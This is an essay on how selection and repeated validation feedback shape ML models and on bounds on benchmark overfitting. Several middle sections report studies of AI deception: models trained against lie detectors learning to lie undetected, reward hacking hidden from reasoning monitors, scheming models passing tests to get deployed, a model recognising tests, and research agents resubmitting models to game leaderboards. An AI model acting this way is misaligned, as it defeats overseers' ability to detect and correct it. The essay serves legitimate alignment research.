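Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, tested how much feedback a research agent needs. Their agents ran on Claude Opus and improved models on eight datasets, which covered census incomes, synthetic gene data, film-review sentiment, CIFAR-10, ImageNet, image generation, reward modelling and language modelling. An agent called the explorer edited the training code, trained a model and submitted it, then used the feedback to decide what to try next. In one experiment, the feedback was a single bit indicating whether the model had beaten the previous best on the validation set.

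They allowed up to 50 submissions and stopped after seven improvements. The first submission always counts as an improvement because there is nothing to beat. A history with seven improvements is therefore a choice of which 6 of the other 49 submissions succeeded:

C(49,6) = 13,983,816 ≈ 2^23.7

The seventh model to become the best so far can therefore carry at most 23.7 bits of information about the validation set. Picking one of 50 fixed models would carry at most 5.6 bits, and 49 unrestricted yes-or-no answers could carry 49 bits.

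Multiplying the chance of a large error by the number of histories gives a guarantee. If N is the number of histories and δ the accepted chance of failure, the measured accuracy is within √(ln(2N/δ)/(2n)) of the true accuracy. With 5,000 validation items and a total failure chance of 5% split over the seven improvements, the margin is 2.4 points for the first model and 4.7 for the seventh. A sharper calculation, which uses the fact that accuracies near 100% vary less, gives these margins for the final models:

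| Dataset | Validation items | Final accuracy (%) | Margin (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gene data | 20,000 | 74.9 | 2.1 |
| Census incomes | 50,000 | 81.9 | 1.2 |
| Film reviews | 20,000 | 94.3 | 1.0 |
| ImageNet | 25,000 | 66.0 | 2.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5,000 | 93.9 | 2.5 |

Accuracy on a further held-out set differed from validation accuracy by at most 1.9 points, within the margins in every case. A one-bit answer still reveals which submission caused a jump, so the attack on the 2015 ladder could begin here too. The guarantee holds for any strategy the agent uses because submissions and improvements are limited.

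On all eight datasets, explorers with one-bit feedback did as well as or slightly better than explorers that saw full scores. With three runs of each kind per dataset, small differences could easily have gone unnoticed. Bertran and colleagues suggest that the agents mostly choose between quite different strategies, whose effects are large enough to show up in a yes-or-no answer. The agents also had all the training data, and learning from it used none of the 23.7 bits.

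### Recipes that fit into a few tokens

The other experiment limited what came out of the search. The explorer saw full scores and ran for up to several hundred rounds. A second agent then compressed each improved strategy into a prompt of at most 64 or 32 tokens. A third agent, the reproducer, received only this prompt, the training data and some starter code, and trained a model without seeing the validation set. If the reproducer's model did as well as the explorer's, the explorer's success couldn't have depended on much information about the validation set. The method builds on Arora and Zhang's proposal to measure this dependence by the length of the shortest description that an informed reader would need to reproduce the model.

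At both prompt lengths, the reproducer came within 5% of the explorer's score, or beat it, at 38 of 41 improvements. The three failures were on ImageNet and CIFAR-10. But the 5% criterion is very loose for some datasets. With an empty prompt, the reproducer averaged 91.1% on film reviews and 79.2% on census incomes, already within 5% of the final accuracies in the table above, so the passes on those two datasets are weak evidence. A pass on the gene data is much stronger evidence, because an empty prompt gave only 61.8% there.

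The clearest result comes from language modelling, where the explorer had developed a 12-layer model with about 30 settings that differed from the defaults. Bertran and colleagues compressed this recipe into prompts ranging from 64 tokens down to 4, and gave each prompt to five reproducers. Performance held at 16 tokens and fell sharply at 8, when the prompt no longer included the batch size, the width of certain layers or a normalization step in the attention mechanism.

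Sixteen tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 can still carry up to 266 bits, although meaningful recipes make up a tiny share of all possible strings. The formal guarantee is correspondingly weak, with a margin of about 20 points for a 32-token prompt and 5,000 validation items at the same vocabulary size. The prompts also work only because they draw on the reproducer's extensive prior knowledge. For example, the word "Muon" was enough to specify an optimization algorithm.

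Bertran and colleagues then checked whether the test could detect deliberate overfitting. They told explorers to maximize the validation score by any means and gave them the validation data itself. On some datasets they also shrank the validation set or added wrong labels. The explorers trained on the validation data. At 38 of 102 improvements, the validation score was more than 10% better than the held-out score. In all 38 of these cases, and in 6 of the other 64, reproducers with 128-token prompts failed to match the explorer.

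This was an easy test, because the reproducers had no validation data to train on and were told to ignore any advice to use it. It shows that the method can detect gross cheating, but an explorer that gained half a point by luck, for example by picking the best of several seeds, would pass.

Neither experiment rules out that the language model saw some of these public datasets in its own training. It could then contain information about the validation set that never passed through the prompt or the one-bit answers. Bertran and colleagues think this is unlikely to explain their results, because the explorers improved gradually and very short prompts failed. They acknowledge that datasets collected after the model's training would be a better test.

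### Natural selection

Natural selection also builds up bits over many rounds. *On Non-Random Mating, Adaptive Evolution, and Information Theory* names the geneticist Motoo Kimura as one of the first to treat natural selection as a way to gain information about the environment. Suppose one individual in 1,024 carries a useful gene variant, and the variant spreads until everyone has it. In the simplest model, this takes log2 1,024 = 10 bits of selection, the same as picking Lark from 1,024 possible paths. If carriers have 1% more offspring, the spread takes about 1,400 generations. A stronger advantage speeds up the spread but doesn't change the total of 10 bits.

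*Selection As Noisy Channel*, a blog post by Fruit of Preterition that collects classical results, explains how finite populations add noise. Each generation is a random sample of the one before, so a variant's frequency drifts by chance, and drifts more in small populations. Selection can transmit at most roughly ½·ln(1 + N·V) nats per generation, where N is the effective population size and V is the variance of log fitness. With 10,000 individuals and a typical fitness difference of 1%, this limit is half a bit. Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022) prove a general bound on the rate in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*. They find that selection needs the least variation in fitness per bit when it acts weakly on each part of the genome, as it does for traits that depend on many genes with small effects. Such traits resemble the 20 design choices.

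Selection can favor small advantages despite random drift because it acts on them every generation. In one generation, the effect of an advantage s is roughly s√N times the size of drift, where N is the population size. Over 1/s generations, the effect grows faster than the drift, and the ratio becomes √(Ns). Selection can therefore favor an advantage of 0.1% in a population well above 1,000, even though drift would hide it in a single generation. A developer who scores each change only once doesn't get the benefit of this averaging.

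Sexual reproduction can combine useful variants that arose in different individuals, much as a developer combines changes from separate experiments. *On Non-Random Mating* credits David MacKay with showing that populations gain information faster this way than by asexual reproduction.

Developing a recipe differs from natural selection in where the variants come from, how long they last and how they are tested. Mutations arise without regard to whether they will help, while developers and research agents propose changes they have reason to think will work. Mutation also keeps damaging genes that already work, so much of natural selection goes into preserving old information, whereas a saved recipe doesn't decay. Natural selection tests every variant again in each generation, under new conditions. Developers usually score all their candidates on the same validation set, so a recipe that happens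 to suit those items keeps that advantage in every later comparison.

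## How does changing the recipe differ from picking among finished models?

A developer who picks among finished models leaves the recipe unchanged, draws models from the base distribution and keeps one that passes a test, so the result is a typical member of the group that passes. Changing the recipe changes the base distribution, and every later model comes from the new distribution.

If Lark fails a test by inventing too many diagnoses, the company can discard it and train another model from a new seed, or it can change the recipe by adding training letters that contain no diagnosis. A new seed can only produce the kinds of model that the old recipe already produced some of the time, but the new recipe may produce models that the old one almost never did. Those models might invent fewer diagnoses, or they might have learned what the test letters look like.

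### Discarding the failures

MacDermott's 2025 post on misalignment detectors describes a case where picking among finished models works well. A developer has a list of ideas for training an aligned model (one that pursues what its developers intend), but only 10% of the ideas work. A test passes 90% of aligned models and fails 90% of misaligned ones. The developer trains a model using a random idea from the list, discards the model if it fails, and repeats until one passes.

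Out of 1,000 such models, 100 are aligned, and 90 of those pass. Of the 900 misaligned models, 90 also pass. Half of the models that pass are aligned, up from a tenth before filtering. The pass rate is 18%, so the developer trains 5.6 models on average to get one that passes, and the filter supplies log2(1/0.18) = 2.47 bits of selection. The aligned share grows by a factor of 5, or 2.32 bits. The 0.15-bit difference comes from discarding one aligned model in ten.

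Much of this selection does not increase the share of aligned models. Raising that share from 10% to 50% accounts for only 0.74 of the 2.47 bits, measured as KL divergence. Another 1.66 bits come from favouring, among misaligned models, the one in ten that passes.

A second test with the same accuracy and independent errors would raise the aligned share to 90%, but would require about 11 models per success. MacDermott also concedes that filtering helps little from a worse starting point. If 1% of models are aligned and they are only twice as likely to pass as the others, the filter raises the share to 2%. Getting past 50% would take seven such tests with independent errors.

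### Training against the test

The developer could instead change the loss to penalize failing the test. MacDermott assumes that the test is easy to get around, meaning that any misaligned model that fails it has nearly the same weights as a misaligned model that passes. Gradient descent would then probably turn detectable misalignment into undetectable misalignment, and the share of aligned models would stay near 10%.

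MacDermott compares the difference to two people who each want to give a million pounds to a French speaker. Alice stops strangers and asks them to translate "I want a million pounds", and the first to succeed does speak French. Bob advertises the question on a poster round the corner, so the first passer-by looks up the translation and collects the money.

The 50% figure follows from Bayes' rule, because the models that pass are a random sample of all the models that would. The 10% figure is a judgement, because gradient descent doesn't sample at random and its result depends on the whole path it takes, as MacDermott acknowledges. According to a post written in reply, closeness in weights isn't enough to predict the result either. If the rest of the loss already gives misaligned models that fail a 10-unit advantage over those that pass, a 1-unit penalty will hardly move them, but if it gives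 neither an advantage, the same penalty could push them all into passing. The penalty could also act early in training, when it might make the model more aligned before there is any misalignment to hide.

The evidence so far is mixed. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) trained language models with a lie detector that read the model's internal activity. The detector helped label pairs of answers, one truthful and one deceptive. The reward was 1 for a truthful answer, 2 for a lie that the detector missed, and −1 for a lie that it caught. If the detector catches a fraction t of lies, the average reward for a lie is 2 − 3t, which is more than the reward for the truth only when t is below a third. Against a better detector, a model gains from lying only if it finds lies that the detector tends to miss.

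When models were trained against a lie detector with a method that let them explore by learning from their own new answers, deception rates could exceed 85%, even though the starting models had already been through honesty training. The same method produced honest models when the detector caught enough of the lies, or when a strong enough penalty kept the model close to its starting point. A method that learned only from a fixed set of answers kept deception below 25% at realistic detection rates. Training against a test can therefore lead to a rate far above or far below what one would expect from MacDermott's argument.

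A less deliberate case comes from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). In a small run separate from any production model, training put pressure on the model's written reasoning. Terms related to reward hacking (getting reward by a shortcut that defeats the purpose of the task) became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% at the end. In a comparable run without this pressure, mentions of hacking stayed about constant. A developer who judged the first run by the model's reasoning would have thought the model was improving.

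### When the ideas fail together

A commenter under MacDermott's post objects that real training ideas are not independent. Many of them would work if alignment is easy, and almost none would if it is hard. The same community thought of them all, and to an outsider many would look like the same idea with different settings.

If the objection holds, the test can lose its whole benefit. Suppose there is a 10% chance that every idea on the list works and a 90% chance that none does. A single model still has a 10% chance of being aligned, and if the first one passes, the chance is 50%, as before. But a developer who keeps going until something passes will end up with a passing model in either case, and that model has only a 10% chance of being aligned. The test therefore helps only if the developer is willing to stop without a passing model. A pass on the second attempt leaves the chance at 10%,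 and a pass on the third leaves it at 1.2%, because two failures are strong evidence that nothing on the list works.

Most cases will be milder. If it is equally likely that 20% of the ideas work and that none do, repeating until a model passes produces an aligned model 35% of the time. MacDermott accepts that filtering helps only when some ideas work and others don't, but doubts that every idea would work even if alignment were easy.

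### When the scores suggest the next idea

MacDermott also acknowledges that developers don't normally draw ideas at random. They search adaptively, and they usually want the highest score they can get, not just any score above a threshold. MacDermott still thinks validation involves a lot of trying things until one works, and is plausibly much closer to random search than to gradient descent. Overfitting to validation data happens, but it is much less of a problem in practice.

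This is reasonable for ordinary accuracy, though I would be slower to extend it to alignment tests.

In the example, misaligned models that pass make up 9% of the base distribution, so a badly aimed search needs only 3.5 bits to guarantee that it produces one. Under the ceiling on adaptive search, as few as four yes-or-no answers can supply those bits.

Another commenter describes a range of ways to respond to a detector of bad motives. The developer could:

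- put the detector's output in the loss
- leave it out of the loss but keep adjusting the recipe until the detector stops firing
- work out what went wrong inside the model and change the training to fix that
- stop altogether and look for a different way to build AI.

One commenter would train on almost none of the available detectors, adjust recipes against some of them, and save the best for deciding whether to raise an alarm. Each of these uses puts less pressure on models to conceal their motives than the one before. Saving the best detectors seems sensible, since a detector that has guided many redesigns provides poor evidence that the redesigns worked.

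### When redesign wins

The reply to MacDermott argues that a developer can afford to weaken a test if the same change makes enough models aligned. With A for an aligned model and T for a model that passes the test, Bayes' rule gives

odds(A | T, training) = [P(T | A, training) / P(T | not A, training)] × odds(A | training)

The odds are the chance that a model is aligned divided by the chance that it isn't. The fraction in square brackets measures how well the test separates the two kinds of model. Changing the recipe can change both that fraction and the odds before the test. In MacDermott's example, the fraction is 0.9/0.1 = 9 and the odds before the test are 1/9, so the odds afterwards are 1, which means a 50% chance that the model is aligned.

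Suppose the developer redesigns the recipe to do better on the test, and 80% of misaligned models now pass. Aligned models still pass 90% of the time. The result depends on how many more models the redesign makes aligned:

| Strategy | Aligned before the test | Misaligned models that pass | Aligned among those that pass | Models trained per pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the recipes and filter | 10% | 10% | 50% | 5.6 |
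| Redesign with a large benefit | 60% | 80% | 63% | 1.2 |
| Redesign with a small benefit | 30% | 80% | 33% | 1.2 |

In both redesigns the fraction falls from 9 to 1.125, a loss of 3 bits of evidence. The large benefit more than makes up for this by multiplying the odds before the test by 13.5, which adds 3.75 bits. The small benefit adds only 1.95 bits. The pass rate would be almost the same in either case, 86% or 83%, so the developer couldn't tell from the test which redesign had happened.

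Filtering also requires a budget for several runs. A company that can afford five runs, and releases the last model even if it fails, gets an aligned model 32% of the time under the first strategy. A company that can afford only one run gets an aligned model 10% of the time, because it releases the model whatever the result. The reply therefore favours shaping the recipe when each run is very expensive.

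It also suggests using a good test on throwaway runs to learn which ideas are bad, and claims that this always beats discarding models one at a time. The advantage depends on where the test's errors come from. Suppose each idea always produces aligned models or always produces misaligned ones, and the test's errors are independent between runs. Then an idea that passes twice is 90% likely to be good. But if an idea produces misaligned models that the test consistently misses, a second pass provides no further evidence that the idea is good.

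### Tests that favour models seeking deployment

Mallen's behavioral selection model describes what this combination of training and testing might do to an AI's motives. In this model, an AI is a collection of patterns of computation, and a pattern gains influence when the behaviour it causes leads training or developers to keep it. Several kinds of motive can earn full reward in training. The AI's motive might be the reward itself. It might instead be a goal in the distant future, with the AI behaving well so that it will be deployed and can pursue that goal, which Mallen calls scheming. The AI might also have a mixture of narrower drives that happen to work on the training tasks.

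Developers then test the model on something that training didn't reward. For example, they might run an "honest test", truthfully offering the model a high reward for doing something harmful or useless. A model that wants reward takes the offer, even if it knows that the developers will then train it to stop doing so. The test therefore exposes the same motive that training favours. A model that wants to be deployed turns the reward down, if it is capable enough to understand the consequences of accepting.

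Suppose 70% of the models a recipe produces seek reward, 25% have the intended motives and 5% seek deployment. The tests pass 10%, 90% and 95% of these groups respectively. Among the models that pass, 20% seek reward, 66% have the intended motives and 14% seek deployment. The filter has helped a lot, but it has also nearly tripled the share that seek deployment, and there is still about one of them for every five well-motivated models. Picking can't improve that ratio if the tests don't distinguish between the two.

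Changing the recipe can raise or lower the ratio. If the company keeps adjusting the recipe until almost every model passes, the new recipe may produce more models with the intended motives, or more models that recognise tests and behave well in them. Mallen warns of the second outcome, in which developers end up training against something closely related to their own evaluations, and thinks this happened to some extent with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 Anthropic model.

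Pan notes that Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested much more often than its predecessor, which seems to have made it look better in alignment tests. According to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested*, the model sometimes misbehaved more when researchers suppressed its internal representations of being in a test. Even then, it was at least as well aligned as earlier Claude models. Anthropic found that the model's recognition of tests grew stronger during training. These findings don't establish that developers' redesigns caused this recognition, since a more capable model might learn to recognise tests anyway.

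Mallen has since stressed that the model leaves out how AIs might change their own motives by reflecting on them, or pick up motives from one another during deployment. Mallen thinks reflection could be the main influence, and no test before release would select for or against motives that form afterwards.

### Counting a redesign

The large redesign in the table raises the share of aligned models from 10% to 63%. Almost all of this improvement comes from the new recipe, because the filter passes 86% of models and so supplies only 0.22 bits of selection. Comparing the recipe with one alternative before adopting it would have added at most 1 bit.

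Like the ceiling on adaptive search, a count of trials puts no limit on what the designer already knew. A researcher who reads about a new training objective, tries it once and keeps it has made one comparison, but random edits to the training code might not produce that objective in a trillion attempts. The missing bits came from the researcher and from the people whose work the researcher had read. (Some of those people had run many trials of their own, so part of this knowledge is an inherited recipe.)

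For the same reason, the n-fold limit on rare traits doesn't apply when the recipe changes. A single change to the training data could make a one-in-a-million trait common, even if nobody scored any models.

Description length, the number of bits needed to tell a competent reader what changed, captures some of what the trial count misses. But it depends on the reader, and a change with a very short description can have a large effect, as the one-word name of an optimization algorithm did for Bertran and colleagues' agents. To measure the effect, the developer would have to train many models under both recipes and compare how often a trait appears. If the share of aligned models rose from 10% to 60% before any test, the divergence on that trait would be 1.08 bits. Training that many large models would be far too expensive, so a ledger should probably list redesigns separately and not convert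 them into bits.

### Human ideas and automated search

In August 2026 Chen and colleagues published a comparison that gives some figures on this. They asked 28 researchers with experience in AI safety for ideas to reduce particular failures, such as deception or giving in to jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around safety training), in small language models. The researchers had up to eight hours for each idea and submitted 30, covering seven kinds of failure. They never saw a score and couldn't revise their ideas. For each kind of failure, a team of five AI agents had up to 48 hours to propose methods, train the model, see the scores and try again.

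A method's score was the share it closed of the gap between the untrained model and perfect performance, combined over three to five benchmarks, or zero if it clearly damaged the model's general abilities. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after 6.4 hours on average. In Chen and colleagues' results on jailbreaks, the best of seven human ideas closed 10% of the gap, and the best of 152 agent methods closed 67%. On sycophancy, the best of four human ideas closed 12%, and the best of 221 agent methods closed 26%.

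Picking the best of 152 methods supplies up to 7.2 bits, compared with 2.8 for the best of seven. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that taking the maximum of noisy scores favours the agents. With four benchmarks of about 200 test items each and an untrained model that gets half the items right, the noise in the combined score has a standard deviation of about 3.5 points. By a rough estimate, the best of 150 equally good methods would gain about 9 points by luck. Luck could therefore explain much of the lead on sycophancy, but little of the 57-point lead on jailbreaks.

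Some agents tried to exploit this noise. Of 39 cheating methods that a monitor caught, 26 consisted of resubmitting the same model in the hope of a better score, and one of these reached the top three on its leaderboard. One agent called this "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model", which also describes choosing among seeds when a recipe's seeds don't differ in quality.

For deception, the best human idea and the best agent method were both to train the model to give the honest answer it would give without pressure, and they differed mainly in refinements. The agents' advantage therefore doesn't seem to have come from deeper insight. The comparison measures how much repeated feedback adds to a reasonable idea more than it measures who has better ideas.

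Starting the agents from a human idea didn't help either. Scores were similar across 30 runs that started from one and 30 that didn't. In a separate experiment on jailbreaks, giving five agents five different human ideas made the search more varied at first, but the extra variety disappeared within about 20 methods. These results are weaker evidence against human insight than they seem, because every team had already read a survey of published research. In single runs on sycophancy without internet access, agents with a survey closed 29.4% of the gap and agents without one closed 20.7%, though repeated runs can differ by more than that.

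Experiments that restricted what the agents could change give the clearest evidence that a count of trials can mislead. On sycophancy, agents limited to ordinary supervised training (imitating example answers) closed at most 6.0% of the gap when they used unaltered public data, and at most 4.5% when they could build their own. Chen and colleagues then gave agents with free choice of data one more mechanism, which trains the model to match the output probabilities of a teacher version of itself, and the best score rose to 18.7%. With no restrictions, it reached 26.4%. The agents with the lowest score had proposed the most methods, so extra trials hadn't made up for the missing mechanism. Each condition was a single run on one small model, but the difference between 4.5% and 18.7% is large.

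Changing the recipe also led to overfitting when there were too few tests. A team that saw scores from only one benchmark for prompt injection (instructions hidden in the text a model processes) closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. The same method closed 2.0% of the gap on one related benchmark and −11.9% on another, where it did worse than no training. Three larger teams, each working on a different jailbreak benchmark, saw similar results. Searches that used several benchmarks did better. For all ten failures that the agents worked on, the top method also beat the untrained model on an unseen benchmark.

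Even with several benchmarks, the final gains on the deception leaderboard may have achieved little. Chen and colleagues audited four methods from different leaderboard positions by having another AI model try to provoke deception in long conversations. A judge scored the results from 1 to 10, where lower is safer. The untrained model scored 7.5, a method near the middle of the leaderboard scored 5.4, and the winner scored 5.7.

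## How much has the whole field selected its training methods?

A developer who runs a single experiment still uses a heavily selected recipe. Suppose a hundred research groups each try ten variants of a training method on the same benchmark. The group with the best score publishes its variant, and everyone else copies it. A developer who then downloads the code and trains one model adds 0 bits of selection. But that round of research has already put up to log2 1,000 ≈ 10 bits into the recipe, and the next round starts from that recipe.

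Nobody can count these candidates directly, because the 999 losing variants mostly go unreported. In *Rip van Winkle's Razor*, Arora and Zhang (2021) describe how image recognition teams search automatically through huge numbers of models, publish only the best, and borrow design ideas and code from earlier papers. Each published model therefore carries some information about the test set, which later models inherit.

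People who copy code can also copy its practice of selecting on test data. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, collect examples from widely used software. The official ImageNet example for PyTorch, a common library for training networks, scores the model after every epoch on the images that researchers use to report results, and keeps the best checkpoint. RoBERTa's developers kept the checkpoint of their model, a successor to BERT, with the best validation accuracy and reported that accuracy as their result.

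### A referee who slept through the research

Since the number of candidates is unknown, Arora and Zhang measure the description length of the recipe that the search produced. They imagine a referee who knows everything humanity knew when the test set was new, and nothing discovered since. A model's description length is the fewest bits that would let this referee reproduce the claimed result from the public training data.

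For ImageNet, the referee knows the field only up to 2012. A description can be short when it relies on methods known by then, but it must spell out later ones, so that any influence of the test set on the choice of method is counted. "Train with momentum 0.9" is enough, because researchers already understood momentum, a way of smoothing successive weight updates. Batch normalization has to be explained in full, since it came later and may have caught on because it raised scores on ImageNet.

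The trained weights don't add to the length, because the referee starts from random weights and trains a new model. A recipe counts as reproducible only if it works for, say, at least half of all seeds. A recipe that depends on a lucky seed has to include that seed, and naming the best of Picard's 10,000 seeds would add about 13 bits.

### Counting the bits in a description

Arora and Zhang described two image classifiers, ResNet-152 and DenseNet-264, using English, equations and diagrams. The number in each name is the number of layers.

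They try two rates for English. The first, 1 bit per character, is roughly what a good language model needs to encode Wikipedia. The second, 10 bits per word, is based on the simplified English of aircraft maintenance manuals, which has 875 approved general words (log2 875 ≈ 9.8). They argue that training a neural network is at least as simple as flying an airliner, so a vocabulary of that size should be enough. The first rate may be too low, since terse phrases like "resize its shorter side to 256" are less redundant than an encyclopedia article.

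They turn each equation into a graph and count the bits needed to write the graph down. Batch normalization, for example, rescales each neuron's output x using its mean μ and variance σ² over the current batch:

BN(x) = b + g · (x − μ) / √(σ² + 0.01)

where b and g are trainable. The graph has 12 points (seven quantities and five operations) and 12 arrows. Each arrow takes 5 bits, 4 for the point it leads to and 1 for the order of the terms, which makes 60. Picking the five operations from a list of 25 takes 5 bits each, and the constant 0.01 takes 8, which adds 33. The total is 93 bits, or about 100 as Arora and Zhang round it.

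Network architectures can be described the same way, with 4 bits to pick each layer from a list of ten types, plus bits for its size. ResNet-152 mostly repeats one kind of block, so once that block is defined, describing the whole chain of layers takes only 86 bits.

The description length also depends on whether the referee knows AlexNet, the network that won the 2012 ImageNet contest and set off the current wave of deep learning. Its developers had worked on the 2010 version of the dataset, and their paper was due before the 2012 contest began, so the 2012 test images may not have influenced AlexNet at all. ResNet and DenseNet reuse its methods of altering training images and its training and testing procedures. If the referee already knows these, the descriptions are 303 to 526 bits shorter.

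| What the referee knows, and how English counts | ResNet-152 (bits) | Bound on its true error | DenseNet-264 (bits) | Bound on its true error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet known, 1 bit per character | 426 | 7.39% | 362 | 8.08% |
| AlexNet known, 10 bits per word | 556 | 7.89% | 454 | 8.47% |
| AlexNet unknown, 1 bit per character | 729 | 8.49% | 741 | 9.55% |
| AlexNet unknown, 10 bits per word | 1,032 | 9.49% | 980 | 10.35% |

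On ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, which researchers use as a test set, the measured top-5 error was 4.49% for ResNet-152 and 5.29% for DenseNet-264. Top-5 error is the share of images for which the right label isn't among the model's five best guesses.

### From bits to a guarantee

The bounds follow from the same argument as the guarantee for one-bit feedback, with possible descriptions in place of possible histories. For one fixed model with true error p, the chance that its measured error on N images is at least ε too low is at most e^(−Nε²/(2p(1−p))). There are 2^s descriptions of s bits, and the referee knows nothing about the test set, so the chance that this happens for any of the resulting models is at most 2^s times this bound.

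Arora and Zhang apply this to every length up to C bits and accept a total failure chance of δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, every model f with a description that short satisfies

true error ≤ test error + √(2 ln 2 · p(1−p) · (|f| + log2(C/δ)) / N)

where |f| is the description length and p is now the value of the whole right-hand side, so finding the bound means solving for p. They use N = 50,000, C = 5,000 and δ = 0.05, which makes log2(C/δ) about 16.6. For ResNet-152 at 426 bits:

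0.0449 + √(2 × 0.693 × 0.0739 × 0.9261 × 442.6 / 50,000) ≈ 0.0739

Overfitting to the test set can therefore have improved ResNet-152's test result by at most 2.9 points under the shortest description and 5.0 under the longest. For DenseNet-264, the corresponding limits are 2.8 and 5.1 points. The true amount could be zero.

The argument gives the referee the training data without counting any bits for it, which is safe only if the data are independent of the test set. Language models trained on recent web text often violate this condition. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that some base models (models before post-training) can reproduce complete test questions and reference answers that were not in their input. Giving no credit for leaked examples lowered some models' scores substantially and changed their ranking. This inflation comes from gradient descent on the leaked text,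 so it can occur even if the developer trains only one model and selects nothing.

### Thirty bits and four hundred

Counting the candidates as one flat pool gives far fewer bits than these descriptions contain. If the whole field had trained a billion models and picked the best in a single comparison, the choice would have supplied 30 bits. A 426-bit description is one of about 10^128 possibilities, far more than the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe. Nobody could find a particular recipe among that many possibilities by trying them in one batch.

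Selection that accumulates over rounds can explain part of the gap. If researchers pick one of 20 variants in each of 100 rounds, and build the next 20 on the winner, they can accumulate up to 432 bits with 2,000 runs. Groups that work in parallel and then combine their improvements can accumulate bits even faster.

Much of the rest probably never came from the benchmark. Batch normalization takes 93 bits to describe, but suppose its inventors worked out the formula on paper and the field then used ImageNet only to decide whether to adopt it. At most 1 of the 93 bits would then have come from ImageNet, and the others from the inventors' knowledge. Some bits also record choices that hardly matter. The constant 0.01 takes 8 bits, although other small numbers would probably work about as well, and perhaps nobody compared them.

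Description length therefore gives only an upper bound on how much ImageNet selected these recipes. A 426-bit recipe can't carry more than 426 bits of information about the test images, but it could easily carry only 20. Bertran and colleagues, whose agents reproduced models from very short prompts, describe a typical surviving strategy as a short list of familiar choices, such as an architecture family, an optimizer and a schedule. Such a list leaves little room for details of particular test images.

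The ceiling also covers only one benchmark and only the years since its creation. Researchers had already selected momentum and convolutional layers (which scan an image with small filters) on older problems, and the referee knows about both. A referee whose knowledge stopped in 1970 would need a much longer description.

### New test sets for old benchmarks

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) retested models from about a decade of research on new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, to find out how much overfitting had happened. They followed the original procedures closely when building the test sets, taking images from the same sources and reusing the labelling instructions. Two of the researchers stood in for the students who had labelled CIFAR-10.

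Every model was less accurate on the new images, by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. Chance in drawing the new images could explain only about 1 point of the drop, so either the new images were harder or the models had overfitted to the old ones.

The pattern across models helps to separate these. Researchers had tuned later models on top of years of earlier results, so overfitting should have hit the later models hardest. Instead, the better models lost less:

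- ImageNet: new accuracy ≈ 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 points
- CIFAR-10: new accuracy ≈ 1.69 × old accuracy − 72.7 points

Each point gained on the old ImageNet images corresponded to 1.11 points on the new ones, and the order of the models barely changed. On the new images, accuracy fell by 11.0 points for a method from before the deep-learning era and by 10.7 for the top network. Recht and colleagues also recovered the original ImageNet accuracies almost exactly by using only the easiest of their candidate images, and they conclude that harder images caused most of the drop.

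In their history of the ImageNet contest, the best entry had a top-5 error of 11% in 2013 and 7% in 2014. Even the loosest description-length bound for ResNet-152, 9.49%, is below the 2013 error, but no bound in the table is low enough to prove an improvement on 2014. The new test set provides much stronger evidence of progress than the theorem does.

Rebuilding a test set can change its difficulty, and Arora and Zhang point out that a test set of one-time events, like stock prices, can't be rebuilt. Kaggle competitions don't need a rebuilt test set, because Kaggle normally splits each test set at random into one part for the public ranking and another for the final ranking. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* covers 120 competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each. In most of the 34 that used plain accuracy, the average gap between the two parts was less than 2 points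 in either direction. Five had larger gaps in the direction that overfitting would produce. One of these had a split that wasn't properly random, and the other four had very small test sets, including one with recordings from only seven people.

The leading submissions showed signs of mild overfitting. In the four most popular accuracy competitions, one of which had over 35,000 submissions, gaps too large to be chance were more common among the top 10% of submissions than among contestants' first attempts, but the gaps were at most about 1 point. The study suggests 10,000 items as a reasonable minimum for a test set, and many language model benchmarks are far smaller.

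A Kaggle competition usually lasts a few months, so it tests the effect of heavy test-set reuse but not of inheriting methods over a decade. The ImageNet study covers a decade but can't hold difficulty constant. Together, they suggest that large overfitting is unlikely on either kind of benchmark.

Fregonara and colleagues tested the forbidden practice of selecting models by test score. They trained 36,000 small models on five benchmarks, in groups of 30 random configurations, and picked the best of each group once by validation score and once by test score. Picking by test score inflated accuracy by 0.08 to 0.18 points on CIFAR-10 and by 1.3 to 2.8 points on RTE, a small language benchmark. When every architecture got this advantage, the winner stayed the same on all five benchmarks. When only one architecture at a time got it, 18 of 40 overtook a rival. So the practice does the most damage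 when only some researchers follow it. They acknowledge that random search is a weak way to overfit, and that adaptive search might produce larger gaps.

### Why reuse does so little harm

Worst-case theory allows far more overfitting than this, so researchers have looked for features of real benchmarks that prevent it. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared 66 ImageNet models. On average, two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of images, compared with 62% if their errors had been independent. If the test set happens to contain many images that suit one model, it probably suits similar models too, and their order stays the same. With 85% agreement, chance shifts the gap between two equally good models by about 0.17 points on 50,000 images, compared with 0.28 points at 62% agreement.

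Mania and colleagues also calculated how many fixed models researchers can score on those images while keeping every measured accuracy within 1 point of the truth, with 95% confidence. The standard calculation allows 257,397 models, or about 18 bits, and accounting for similarity between models allows about four times as many, or 20 bits. A stronger assumption, that some images are easy for every model and errors on the rest are independent, allows about 100 million models, or nearly 27 bits. All three figures are far below the description lengths, so as far as anyone has proved, similarity can't be the whole explanation.

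Mania and colleagues leave open why the models are so similar, but they describe practitioners as building on shared assumptions, past experience and standard practice. An obvious possibility is therefore that new models inherit much from earlier ones. If so, the copying that lets selection accumulate also keeps the test set reliable for longer.

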